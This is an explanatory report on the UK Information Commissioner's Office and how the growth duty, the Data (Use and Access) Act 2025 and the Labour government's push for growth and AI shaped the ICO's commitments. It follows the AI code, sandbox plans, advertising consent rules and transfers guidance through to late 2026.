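# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Labour government's push for growth and AI

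## What is the ICO, and what did the law already require of it on growth?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the United Kingdom's regulator of data protection and freedom of information until 30 September 2026, when a board-led body, the Information Commission, took over its functions. A single official, the Information Commissioner, held the ICO's legal powers. In January 2025 the then Commissioner, John Edwards, sent ministers a letter of commitments on AI and economic growth, at the request of the Labour government that had taken office the previous July. By then the law had required the regulator to consider growth for almost eight years.

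Most of the ICO's work concerned what organisations do with information about people. It handled complaints, published guidance, carried out audits and investigated breaches, mainly under the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. It also enforced the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), which require consent for most cookies and similar tracking. In addition, it ruled on disputes about freedom of information requests to public bodies.

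Neither of the two main laws is specifically about AI, but both apply when it involves "personal data", which the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines broadly as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual. Developers train language models on text copied from the web, much of it about named people, so they need a lawful basis to collect and use it. A bank that lets a model refuse loans with no human involved falls under the rules on automated decisions, which give the applicant a right to contest the result. A chatbot's statement about a real person is also personal data, so the duty to keep such data accurate applies. A model that predicts wear on turbine blades from sensor readings would mostly escape the ICO's attention.

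The ICO's powers ranged from giving advice to imposing heavy fines. It could publish guidance, or advise a company through a regulatory sandbox, in which staff helped an organisation develop a new product but the law still applied. It could issue a reprimand, which recorded that an organisation had broken the law without ordering it to do anything, or an enforcement notice, which ordered steps such as stopping a practice or deleting data. For serious breaches, it could issue a penalty notice of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describe further investigative powers, including powers to make a company pay for a report by an approved expert and to summon people for interview. The Bill for that Act was going through Parliament in the same months that ministers were asking regulators to help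 business.

### The growth duty

The growth duty, in section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, requires anyone exercising a regulatory function it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider how important it is for growth that "regulatory action is taken only when it is needed" and that "any action taken is proportionate". Neither test was new to British regulators, since an Act of 2006 had already listed proportionality among the principles of good regulation. Section 108 added a reason to apply them, which is that needless or excessive action harms the economy.

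Ministers choose which regulatory functions the section covers, and they did so in *The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017*. Its schedule lists the Information Commissioner but excludes functions under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The duty therefore doesn't apply when the ICO rules on whether a ministry must release its emails. It does cover the ICO's other regulatory functions, including those under PECR. The Order also excludes devolved matters and the making of secondary legislation, but this has little effect on the ICO because data protection is a matter for Westminster.

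The term "regulatory function" is broad. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty* (2024), the statutory guidance on section 108, it includes imposing requirements, setting standards, giving guidance and enforcing compliance, but not conducting court proceedings. Writing guidance on AI and serving an enforcement notice on an AI company both count. The business minister Blair McDougall (2026) explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that no list of the regulators concerned can be definitive, because functions change and move between bodies. The department's working list, attached to the letter, includes the ICO.

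The growth duty predates the Labour government. The coalition government announced in December 2012 that it would consult on creating it, and Parliament enacted section 108 in March 2015. The section came into force on 9 March 2017, and the Order applied it to the ICO on 29 March, under a Conservative government. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs pointed out the duty in *ICO statutory duty to promote economic growth* (2021). Its author had wondered why the ICO so often seemed to be cheering for innovation, and conceded that the regulator had a statutory reason to take an interest.

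The post's title overstates the duty, though. A regulator that must "have regard" to growth has to consider it properly and give it due weight, but can still decide the other way. The 2024 guidance says that other duties may take precedence once a regulator has considered growth, and that regulators are independent and best placed to balance their duties. Regulators must also have regard to the guidance itself, but may depart from it where they properly conclude that a provision is irrelevant or outweighed. They should record their reasons for doing so.

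The guidance also limits what a regulator may do in the name of growth. The duty does not excuse a regulator from meeting its other duties or objectives, and regulators are not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections". Having regard to growth does not mean regulating less. The department treats firm enforcement as compatible with growth because companies that break the rules hurt competitors that spend money to comply.

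Other passages favour restraint. The department describes some measures as particularly damaging to growth: orders that stop a business from operating, financial penalties, and publicity that harms public confidence. It asks regulators to recognise that start-ups have difficulty with compliance. It also suggests that the duty can allow a regulator to choose an innovation-friendly option it would otherwise have discounted. An ICO official could use the guidance to justify either imposing a fine or holding back.

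### What the 2025 Act added

Section 91 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added new duties to the Data Protection Act 2018. They took effect on 20 August 2025, seven months after Edwards's letter, in the first stage of the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*.

Section 120A sets out the regulator's principal objective. The regulator must secure "an appropriate level of protection" for personal data, weighing the interests of the people concerned, the organisations holding the data and the wider public, and must also "promote public trust and confidence" in how such data is used. *Will the UK's Data Bill weaken its GDPR core?* (Privacy Laws & Business, March 2025) quoted the objective from the Bill, and *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act coming into force* (2025), from the compliance firm VinciWorks, summarised the enacted version in the same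 terms. Much of the language comes from the 2018 Act as first passed, which required the Commissioner to "have regard to the importance of securing an appropriate level of protection". The regulator must now secure that protection rather than only consider its importance, which on paper strengthens it.

Section 120B comes below the objective and is now in Part 5 of the 2018 Act, *The Information Commissioner* (2018). It requires the Commissioner to have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the importance of preventing and prosecuting crime, the need to safeguard public and national security, and the fact that children merit specific protection. The Commissioner need only consider "such of the following as appear to the Commissioner to be relevant", a qualification that summaries tend to omit. The section covers only functions under the data protection legislation,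 whereas the growth duty extends to PECR.

How much this changed is debatable. The campaign group Open Rights Group, in *DUA Bill*, called the added objectives unnecessary and potentially counterproductive, partly because the growth duty guidance already covered competition. It wanted the law to state clearly that the ICO's job was to investigate infringements and apply data protection rules. In the House of Lords, Chris Holmes's *Amendment 38* proposed limiting the ICO's economic responsibilities to those already in section 108. Parliament still kept innovation and competition in the Act. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), thought the new duties were meant to encourage a growth-friendly approach, but that the ICO's strategic plans showed it was already largely taking these matters into account.

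The more concrete change may be a planning and reporting requirement that the ICO had not faced before. Privacy Laws & Business asked ministers how the growth duty and the new duties would fit together. Ministers replied that the Commissioner would have discretion over how to apply them, but would have to publish a strategy covering all of them, including the growth duty, and report on it to Parliament every year.

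### A worked example

Suppose a start-up sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The ICO discovers that the tool guesses at applicants' health from gaps in their work history, and that nobody has told the applicants. The law gives health data extra protection, and the ICO concludes that the company is breaking it. Staff can send the company written guidance and publish a version for the rest of the industry, or serve an enforcement notice ordering the company to stop.

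The ICO does not consider growth when deciding whether there has been a breach, because none of these duties changes what companies must do. The duties apply when the ICO chooses how to respond. Under its principal objective, it asks what would protect the applicants, who cannot object to an inference they do not know about, and what would maintain public trust in online recruitment. Both considerations favour a response that ends the practice.

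Under section 120B, innovation is relevant because the product is new. Competition is also relevant, because a notice might drive a small entrant out of the market, but leniency would reward it over rivals that paid to do the job lawfully. If sixteen-year-olds apply for jobs through the tool, the provision on children applies too. The Commissioner can leave out crime and national security, which have nothing to do with the case.

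Under the growth duty, the ICO then considers whether a notice is needed and proportionate. If the company has misread the law and will switch off the health inference within a fortnight, guidance may be enough, and a notice would add legal costs and bad publicity for little gain in protection. If the company refuses, the ICO needs the notice, but can keep it proportionate by forbidding the health inference, leaving the rest of the ranking alone, and setting a realistic deadline for a young firm. Either way, staff should record how they weighed growth.

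In a harder, intermediate case, guidance would probably work but would leave applicants exposed for another three months, while a notice would end the practice immediately but cost the company its next round of funding. The statutes do not specify how the ICO should weigh one harm against the other. Protection is the principal objective, so it must carry some weight, but the Commissioner decides, and a court would be slow to overturn the decision if the Commissioner had considered everything required. Ministers' expectations can influence how the Commissioner uses that discretion without any change in the law.

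### The duty in practice

The main evidence on how regulators have responded to the growth duty is *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report to Parliament by the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog. In July 2025 the NAO surveyed 61 regulators and public bodies that the Department for Business and Trade believed were under the duty. Of the 56 that replied, 40 (71%) said they had done something differently because of it.

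The answers from those 40 are more modest than the headline figure. They could choose several changes from a list:

| Change reported | Share of the 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Started a new activity | 35% |
| Introduced training | 35% |
| Introduced external reporting | 33% |
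| Set up a new team | 15% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

Thirteen per cent of 40 is about five regulators. The 71% therefore mostly measures meetings, procedures and training, and it is based on the regulators' own accounts, which the auditors did not check. The published results do not identify the ICO's answers. Some regulators did describe larger effects. The energy regulator Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to accelerate £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid.

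The National Audit Office gives a smaller example from the ICO, an online tool launched in August 2024 that writes privacy notices, the statements in which organisations explain what they do with personal data. By March 2025 about 8,500 visitors had generated a notice with it, some 6,000 of them for businesses. The ICO estimated from its own research that the tool saved businesses £2.93 million in 2024–25. This kind of pro-growth regulation is easy because it makes compliance cheaper without taking anything away from the public. The tool was running months before ministers asked for ideas.

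The government and Parliament did little to check whether the duty worked. The department did not monitor it between 2017 and 2023, and when it invited voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 of the 60 regulators it considered in scope completed one. Ministers have been able to make such reports compulsory since 2016 but have never done so. Economic growth came up in only three of the ICO's 39 appearances before select committees from 2013 to 2025. The auditors could not conclude that the duty had made a material difference to growth, because the government lacked the data.

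They also found that the two departments behind the policy, the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade, had no framework for trade-offs between growth and other aims, and had not asked departments how much risk they wanted regulators to accept. Nearly half of the regulators surveyed (48%) did not know how their sponsor department, the one that oversees them, defined growth. An official deciding the recruitment case above would have had little guidance. In June 2026 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the same two departments lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

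The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 to strengthen the growth duty. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *King's Speech implications for UK regulated companies and their investors* (2026), described the plan as a clear statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining regulators' core functions. The government has also promised that regulators will "continue to prioritise their core duties", as quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). A proposed power for ministers to issue "strategic steers" would be a larger departure from section 108. It would let ministers define what growth means for each kind of regulator, which regulators currently decide for themselves.

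## What did the government ask for, and what did the ICO promise?

On 24 December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer, Chancellor Rachel Reeves and Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote jointly to 17 regulators, including the ICO. They asked each regulator for "five measurable commitments or changes" that it could make in the next year "within a tolerable level of risk" (10 Downing Street, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth*, 2024, the aviation regulator's copy of the letter). They wanted replies by 16 January, 23 days later.

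Ministers also asked what stood in the regulators' way. They offered to consider issuing strategic steers, changing the law, or tidying up conflicting objectives. They wrote that they respected regulators' independence, but also that every regulator should "prioritise growth". That goes further than the growth duty, which only requires regulators to consider growth.

The BBC reported in *Starmer asks UK regulators for ideas to boost growth* that new figures that week suggested the economy had not grown between July and September. The opposition's business spokesman, Andrew Griffith, mocked Starmer for having to "beg his own government" to act.

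On the day the replies were due, Reeves and Reynolds met chief executives of regulators in sectors including rail, water, energy and aviation. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor calls on watchdog bosses to tear down regulatory barriers*, Reeves found some of their ideas promising but wanted more ambition and a change of culture away from "excessively focusing on risk". The regulators replied that they had to balance growth against their other legal responsibilities. Reeves said she was open to hearing where those responsibilities got in the way, and promised to make time for legislation where needed. The Treasury planned to call in all 17 regulators over the following weeks to scrutinise their proposals.

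### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Three days before that meeting, the government had published a plan for AI that also dealt with regulators. Ministers had commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write it soon after the election. Four of the 50 recommendations in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) are about what regulators should do or what they need:

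- The government should fund regulators to build up their AI skills, some of which Clifford thought needed urgent attention.
- Sponsor departments should include safe AI innovation in the strategic guidance they give regulators.
- The government should work with regulators on sandboxes and similar schemes, especially for products such as driverless vehicles, drones and robots.
- All regulators should publish an annual account of how they have enabled growth and innovation driven by AI, with measures such as how long they take to issue guidance.

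Clifford wrote that even then, regulators might have too little incentive to promote innovation on the scale ministers wanted. If the evidence showed that, he said the government should consider more radical changes, such as a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" than existing regulators. The body could issue "pilot sandbox licences" that would override sector regulations for particular AI products, and would take on liability for the risks. He suggested trying this first on a small scale.

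The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) marks all four recommendations "Agree", but its detailed answers are narrower. On funding, the government promised that before the 2025 Spending Review departments would work out what their regulators needed, but it named no sum. Departments would stress AI innovation in their guidance only where they had identified a problem and the law provided for such guidance. Clifford wanted all regulators to be required to report annually. The government instead said it would ask those "with significant AI activities" to do so, and did not mention his measures.

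The government did not respond to the idea of a central body. The trade association techUK, in *The UK's AI moment*, took this to mean agreement in principle without a commitment. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Unpacking the UK AI Action Plan* (2025), described the plan's requests to regulators as a "potentially controversial shift" in their role.

For the ICO, the request for annual reports was the most direct of these, since AI was already one of its priorities. The recommendation on sandboxes covered something the ICO had offered for about five years. The central body could have mattered far more, but its reach was unclear because Clifford wrote of overriding "sector regulations", and data protection law applies to every sector. If the licences had covered data protection law, another body could have overridden rules that the ICO enforced. In the statement that Privacy Laws & Business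 quoted in *UK Government commits to fund regulators to enable AI growth*, Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, did not mention the idea. He said that the ICO was committed to helping organisations innovate while upholding people's rights.

### The January 2025 letter

Edwards replied to ministers on 16 January, the deadline. The ICO (2025) published the letter on 24 January and described its commitments as "ambitious, measurable". Ministers had asked for five commitments, and the ICO (2025) answered under seven headings. Only one of its promises, on training for small firms, had a numerical target. Most of the other figures in the letter describe the size of a market, such as the 7.4% of GDP that Edwards attributed to the data economy.

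Edwards wrote that AI could add £47 billion a year to the economy, and that uncertainty about regulation might deter businesses from investing in it. The £47 billion is for AI's whole potential contribution, and Edwards did not estimate how much of it depended on the ICO's actions.

The ICO's main promise was "a single set of rules" for organisations that develop or use AI. At the time, developers had to piece together its position from several documents, including general guidance on AI, the results of a consultation on generative AI and a report on recruitment tools. *UK pro-growth agenda*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, described a "sprawl of guidance" that organisations found hard to keep up with.

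Edwards was offering "rules" only in a loose sense. The ICO can explain how the law applies when a company trains a model on text from the web, but it cannot change the company's legal obligations. Edwards therefore told ministers that the ICO would support them in legislating to turn the rules into a statutory code of practice. Courts and the regulator must take such a code into account, so a company that followed it would be in a stronger position in a dispute than one relying on ordinary guidance. Edwards promised clarity, which a strict code could provide as well as a lenient one.

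Under the same heading, Edwards promised to carry on with guidance on neurotechnology, cloud computing and internet-connected devices, and to support the government's use of AI in public services.

The ICO promised to launch a training and assurance programme for small firms, called Data Essentials, during 2025–26. It aimed to save businesses £9.1 million over three years. That is about £3 million a year, roughly what the ICO thought its privacy notice tool had saved businesses in 2024–25. The ICO also promised to improve its online advice for them, and was looking at using generative AI to tailor that advice.

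Edwards's most novel idea was an experimentation regime, which would give a business a "time-limited derogation from specific regulatory requirements" to test a new idea under the ICO's supervision. He said Japan and South Korea already had such regimes.

The ICO's existing regulatory sandbox offers organisations advice but does not exempt them from any requirement of data protection law. *The Information Commissioner's Office response to the Department for Business & Trade*, submitted to a consultation on industrial strategy in autumn 2024, describes an organisation in the sandbox that was using thermal images and AI to model the energy performance of homes across whole cities. Under an experimentation regime, the ICO could lift one legal requirement for that organisation for, say, six months, on condition that it kept the images secure and reported what happened.

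A regulator cannot suspend an Act of Parliament. Alone, the ICO can only say that it will not take enforcement action. The company would still be breaking the law, and someone whose data it misused could still sue. Slaughter and May could not tell from the letter whether the ICO thought it could run the scheme without new legislation, and suggested that ministers consider whether an exemption should block private claims too. A year later the ICO (2026) told ministers that data protection rules did not currently permit the real-world testing it had in mind.

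Edwards said the AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended experimentation regimes, which is a generous reading. The plan recommended sandboxes outright, but raised overriding regulations only as part of its conditional idea for a central body. Edwards's version would leave the ICO in charge of exemptions from data protection law.

**Advertising.** Digital advertising adds £129 billion a year to the economy, according to Edwards. PECR requires consent for most of the tracking behind it. The ICO promised to review where that requirement was holding back less intrusive kinds of advertising, such as contextual advertising, which is based on the page rather than the reader (an advertisement for boots beside an article about hiking, for example). It also promised to publish a statement listing low-risk uses of data that it was unlikely to prioritise for enforcement, such as some ways of measuring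 whether an advertisement worked, and to support ministers in removing the consent requirement for those uses through secondary legislation. Edwards also promised a strategy on online tracking and guidance on "consent or pay", the model in which readers either accept tracking or pay for access.

**International transfers.** Transfers of personal data abroad underpin about 40% of UK exports and 20% of imports, Edwards wrote. The ICO would publish new and updated guidance to make these transfers quicker and easier. It would also work with the government to review its assessments of whether trading partners protect personal data adequately.

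**Dealing with several regulators.** The ICO would keep working with the communications, financial and competition regulators through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Edwards asked for simpler legislation on sharing information between regulators. He also suggested the government could pay to continue the forum's AI and Digital Hub, a joint advice service whose pilot was due to end in 2025.

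The last heading, "Partnership with government", mostly covers the government's own programmes. The ICO would write guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Bill once it passed, help with safe data-sharing for the planned National Data Library, and take on a bigger role in cyber security under a separate Bill.

### How much of it was new?

The letter mixes work the ICO was already doing, new work it could do alone, and changes that only ministers or Parliament could make. Sorting the main promises gives roughly this:

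| Heading | Already planned or under way | New and within the ICO's powers | Up to ministers or Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Guidance on neurotechnology, cloud computing and connected devices | A single set of rules, as guidance | Making the rules a statutory code |
| Small firms | Better online advice | Data Essentials programme | None |
| Experiments | Existing sandbox and advice services | A trial based on non-enforcement | Legal exemptions for businesses |
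| Advertising | Online tracking strategy, "consent or pay" guidance | Review of consent rules, statement on low-risk uses | Removing the consent requirement |
| International transfers | Updated guidance | None | Decisions on trading partners |
| Several regulators | Joint work through the forum | None | Simpler information-sharing law, money for the Hub |
| Partnership | Guidance on the new Bill | None | The Bills and the National Data Library |

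Some of these placings are debatable. Data Essentials could move a column to the left, because the ICO had already evaluated a pilot by March 2025. Slaughter and May thought some of the commitments were new, but that the ICO was already known to be planning others. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, was more sceptical. In *ICO measures to drive economic growth*, which covers the version the ICO announced in March, it called the measures "not so much new as re-framed for the growth agenda" and pointed out that statutory guidance on AI was already planned.

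The right-hand column contains the changes that would have mattered most to companies. Edwards wrote four times that the ICO "would support the government" in changing the law, on the AI code, experiments, advertising and information-sharing. Without legislation, a business could get clearer advice and perhaps an assurance that the ICO would leave it alone, but its legal obligations would stay the same. Ministers had invited requests for legislation, but the ICO could not deliver some of its boldest proposals by itself.

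### From seven headings to five commitments

On 17 March 2025 Edwards attended a roundtable with Reeves "to agree the data protection regulator's commitments", according to the ICO's *Package of measures unveiled to drive economic growth* (2025). The same day, the government published its Regulatory Action Plan, HM Treasury's *A New Approach to Ensure Regulators and Regulation Support Growth*. In it, the government promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25% by the end of the Parliament, and said sponsor departments would formally review regulators' performance. According to techUK's *HMT*, major regulators made 60 commitments.

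Five of those came from the ICO, and they correspond to the first five headings of the January 2025 letter. The Treasury left out the other two, which covered joint work with other regulators and help with the government's own Bills. It gave no reason, but it wanted pledges that would tangibly affect growth and that regulators could carry out within 12 months, and neither heading fits that description well.

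The wording also changed between January and March, in ways that made some of the promises sound firmer:

| Subject | January 2025 letter | Regulatory Action Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | A single set of rules, which ministers could make statutory | "Producing a new statutory Code of Practice", now also covering automated decisions |
| Experiments | "Seek to implement" a regime, with support for legislation | Piloting an extension of the sandbox, with exemptions |
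| Advertising | A statement on uses unlikely to be an enforcement priority | "Relaxing enforcement of consent rules" before the law changes, where appropriate |
| Small firms | Launching Data Essentials | Scaling it up |
| International transfers | New and updated guidance | The same, plus updated tools for assessing risk |

Edwards had offered to support an AI measure if ministers legislated for it, and that measure was now listed as something the ICO would produce. It still needed secondary legislation, so the ICO had a public commitment whose timing depended partly on the government.

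The change on advertising may be more significant, because "relaxing enforcement" in anticipation of a law that ministers have yet to make goes further than stating which breaches are low priorities. Every regulator decides which breaches to pursue first, and such a statement makes that choice public. The ICO's own announcement was closer to the January wording. It promised a statement in the autumn on low-risk activities that were unlikely to cause harm or "trigger enforcement action", and on the safeguards it would expect.

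The ICO also explained that it was reviewing the advertising rules because they gave publishers no incentive to choose less intrusive methods. PECR required consent for all profitable digital advertising, however closely a publisher tracked its readers, and tracking was thought to pay better. An exemption for low-risk advertising would give publishers a reason to track less.

The March announcement settled Slaughter and May's question about experiments. During a pilot, the ICO would give businesses "comfort from enforcement" of certain requirements, and the government would then consider whether to legislate for full legal protection. The pilot would start with the consent rules for advertising, so two of the five commitments now overlapped. In a blog post that day, *How our approach to regulation is supporting economic growth* (2025), Edwards wrote more cautiously that the new regime would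 go ahead "if backed by government through new legislation". He was more confident about Data Essentials, describing January's savings target of £9.1 million as the "bare minimum" it would save.

In the same post, Edwards wrote that protecting personal data was still the ICO's primary duty, but that it had choices about how to enforce the law. He said it had chosen to reduce friction and encourage businesses to invest, rather than make them fearful.

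The ICO used the five-part version from then on. In its January 2026 update to ministers, it wrote that the Commissioner had set out "five new initiatives" a year earlier, and reported on them under the first five headings of the original letter. That same month, the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary also asked the ICO for a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation" by the end of May. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May with its plans for the next 12 months, which included the AI code and guidance on AI agents.

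## What had come of the promises by the end of 2026?

By early December 2026 the ICO had completed only one of its five commitments, new guidance on international data transfers. A training platform for small firms had reached the pilot stage. The other three commitments needed ministers or Parliament to act, and the government does not appear to have acted on two of them.

The ICO (2026) reported on all five promises in a letter to ministers on 30 January 2026, signed by its chief executive, Paul Arnold. It later published a longer account of its work in 2025–26. In both, the ICO mostly described its own activities and gave little evidence of what businesses had gained from them.

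| Commitment | Position by early December 2026 | What was still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI rules | Regulations in force requiring a code | The code, apparently even in draft |
| Small firms | Data Essentials pilot, from March 2026 | Evidence of savings |
| Experiments | Feasibility reports, July 2026 | An Act of Parliament |
| Advertising | Review under way in January 2026, outcome unclear | Regulations adding an exception |
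| International transfers | New guidance, January 2026 | Nothing |

### The AI code

In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the ICO said it would publish the code within a year, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It missed that date, partly because the code first needed regulations from the government. Those regulations came into force on 12 May 2026, almost 14 months after the Treasury listed the code among the ICO's commitments.

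Ministers used the "made negative" procedure, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), so the regulations needed no vote unless someone in either House objected. They place no new obligations on businesses. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), describes them as a narrow procedural instrument but expects the code to be the ICO's most significant document on AI so far.

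The code must deal with personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and it must include guidance on children's data. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026), it covers the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, except the Act's part on the intelligence services. It does not cover PECR, which contains the consent rules for cookies.

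The regulations use the existing legislation's definition of automated decision-making but do not define AI. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, reported that the omission was deliberate, so that the ICO could respond to new technology. The minister also described the code as non-binding. A company that departs from it does not automatically break the law, but a court would have to take the code into account.

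An independent panel must consider the code before it goes to Parliament. The regulations keep national security matters out of the panel's remit.

The best indication of the code's contents is draft guidance on automated decisions, on which the ICO consulted from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) confirmed that this guidance would inform parts of the code. Under the draft, a person is meaningfully involved in a decision only if they actively review it before it takes effect. If a manager using the recruitment tool from the earlier example approved 200 rejections with one click, without opening an application, those decisions would count as automated, and the applicants could ask for a human to review them. The ICO's research found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions that count as automated, and that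 several did not know or acknowledge it.

The ICO told a conference on 8 July that the code was due "soon", Slaughter and May reported. Arnold & Porter wrote in August that the code was not expected to take effect until 2027. The contents page of Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026), dated 2 November, still lists an article on what to expect from the code. The ICO does not appear to have published a draft by early December. In August it was still scoping research on how AI affects children. The news service MLex understood that this research would inform the code, so the compulsory section on children may have been some way off.

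### Small firms and international transfers

Edwards had promised to launch Data Essentials during 2025–26. The ICO began piloting the new platform in March 2026, the last month of that financial year. It had already evaluated one pilot a year earlier, so it met the deadline only if a second pilot counts as a launch. The ICO's account of the year gives no figure for the programme's savings, which were meant to reach £9.1 million over three years.

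In July 2025 the ICO did ask organisations about its services more generally. Of those that had heard of the ICO, 74% agreed that its resources made the law's requirements clear, but only 34% agreed that its work reduced the cost of compliance. Both commitments were supposed to save businesses time or money. On this evidence the ICO is better at explaining the law than at making it cheaper to follow, although the survey came before the new platform and the new transfers guidance.

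The ICO published that guidance in January 2026, along with an interactive tool, and more than 1,000 organisations watched a webinar about it in March. The ICO had promised to make transfers "quicker and easier", but it offered no measure of whether they were.

The guidance may also need revising soon. Changes to the law on transfers took effect only in February 2026, and by August the government was consulting on how data protection rules affect AI and international data flows, and whether "more fundamental reform" was needed. Slaughter and May sympathised with organisations that had barely finished adapting to the last round of changes.

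### The experimentation regime

The January 2026 letter does not mention the non-enforcement trial that the ICO had announced in March 2025. Instead, the ICO had obtained money for feasibility and design work from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to get new technologies through regulation faster. By then the ICO was calling the scheme a "statutory regulatory sandbox".

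The ICO wanted evidence on the likely economic benefits, demand from businesses, and what the public would accept. It paid a consultancy £79,873 for the economic research, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2026). To learn the public's views, it used a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate before giving their conclusions. The ICO expected reports on all of this by mid-February and timed the remaining work to inform the AI Growth Lab, the government's proposed scheme for testing AI products under temporarily modified rules. The Lab resembles the pilot licences that Matt Clifford suggested in the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

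The ICO published its conclusions on 30 July 2026. According to a summary by MLex (2026), it found that a sandbox with time-limited exemptions from data protection law was feasible, but would require primary legislation and safeguards for people's rights and the ICO's own independence. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reported that the existing sandbox could not easily accommodate tests on live personal data that pushed against the law's basic principles, or products whose risks several regulators had to assess together.

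Demand looked low. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*, reported the ICO's estimate that about 36 organisations could use the scheme up to 2040, or two or three a year. The existing sandbox had helped more than 25 organisations in its first five years, or about five a year. The ICO still expected "significant" benefits, but with so few participants, those would have to come from a few very successful products or from trials that persuaded Parliament to change the law for everyone.

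The ICO left the next step to the government and presented its work as a contribution to the Regulating for Growth Bill and the AI Growth Lab. Three weeks later, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether ministers intended to legislate for the sandbox. The ICO said that in the meantime it would make its existing sandbox faster and give participants clearer conclusions. These changes are useful but fall far short of the "time-limited derogation" Edwards had proposed.

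### Advertising, worked through

Suppose a local newspaper wants to stop tracking its readers across other sites and instead sell advertisements matched to its articles. Its advertisers still want to know how many people saw each advertisement, and they don't want to pay for showing it to the same reader ten times. To do both, the newspaper stores an identifier on each reader's phone that works only on its own site. Under PECR it needs consent for this, just as it would for a tracker that recorded everything the reader looked at elsewhere. If a reader clicks "reject all", the newspaper can't use the identifier to count that reader or limit how often they see an advertisement.

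The ICO's plan would have helped the newspaper in stages. After reviewing the consent rules, the ICO would publish its statement on low-risk uses. The newspaper could then store the identifier without asking for consent, with little fear of a fine. But it would still be breaking PECR, and a cautious publisher might not want to rely on a regulator's priorities, which can change.

Only ministers could remove that problem. The ICO would send them its evidence, and they could use a new power in Regulation 6A of PECR to add an exception to the consent requirement. The newspaper would then be acting lawfully under PECR. If the identifier counted as personal data, the newspaper would also have to comply with the UK GDPR, so readers would keep some protection.

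In March 2025 the ICO said the statement would come that autumn. In January 2026 it told ministers that it was still "analysing" which low-risk activities could go ahead without consent and would send its evidence in the spring. It did not mention the statement. Its account of 2025–26 covered the other four commitments but did not mention advertising.

It is unclear whether the ICO sent the evidence on time, and ministers do not appear to have added an advertising exception by early December 2026. The ICO did produce guidance on "storage and access technologies", which include cookies. According to Simmons & Simmons' *ICO broadens focus beyond cookies with new guidance on tracking tech*, the guidance is meant to clarify the legal requirements. The newspaper would therefore understand its position better than in January 2025, but would still have to ask for consent.

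Little seems to have come of the promise to relax enforcement. That might relieve privacy campaigners, but it also meant publishers lost an incentive to choose less intrusive advertising.

### How much was the ICO's help worth?

In its January 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, the ICO estimated that it had generated "around £233 million of economic value" for UK businesses over five years, a figure taken from its 2025 report on how it enables businesses. The letter presented this as a central estimate, but the ICO's account of 2025–26 more carefully gave it as an upper limit, "up to approximately £233 million", an average of about £47 million a year.

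The total combines money that organisations saved with opportunities for growth that the ICO's support helped them to find. The ICO did not explain in either document how it measured these or which five years it meant. Savings are easier to estimate than growth. The ICO's estimate for its privacy notice tool would be about 6% of the total's annual average. To estimate growth, someone has to judge how a company would have done without the ICO's advice, and a company that has just received free advice may overestimate its value.

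As the ICO describes it, the £233 million estimate covers benefits to organisations and not costs to the public. If guidance encouraged a company to use people's data in a way that harmed them, their losses would not reduce the estimate, and it would not increase if an enforcement notice protected a million people from fraud. It can show that some businesses found the ICO useful, but not whether the ICO struck the right balance between growth and protection. The ICO does publish impact assessments for some individual measures, such as its work on internet-connected devices, to check that its plans are proportionate.

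The estimate is also very weak evidence about the five commitments, because the ICO produced it in 2025, before the transfers guidance and the new Data Essentials platform existed. And £47 million is small compared with the economy Edwards was describing. If British GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, the data economy's 7.4% share is about £220 billion, and £47 million is about 0.02% of that.

### A second request, and an empty entry

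In January 2026, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Peter Kyle, then Business Secretary, asked the ICO to produce a plan on AI and build on its growth commitments. The request for a plan went to 19 regulators, according to Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation*.

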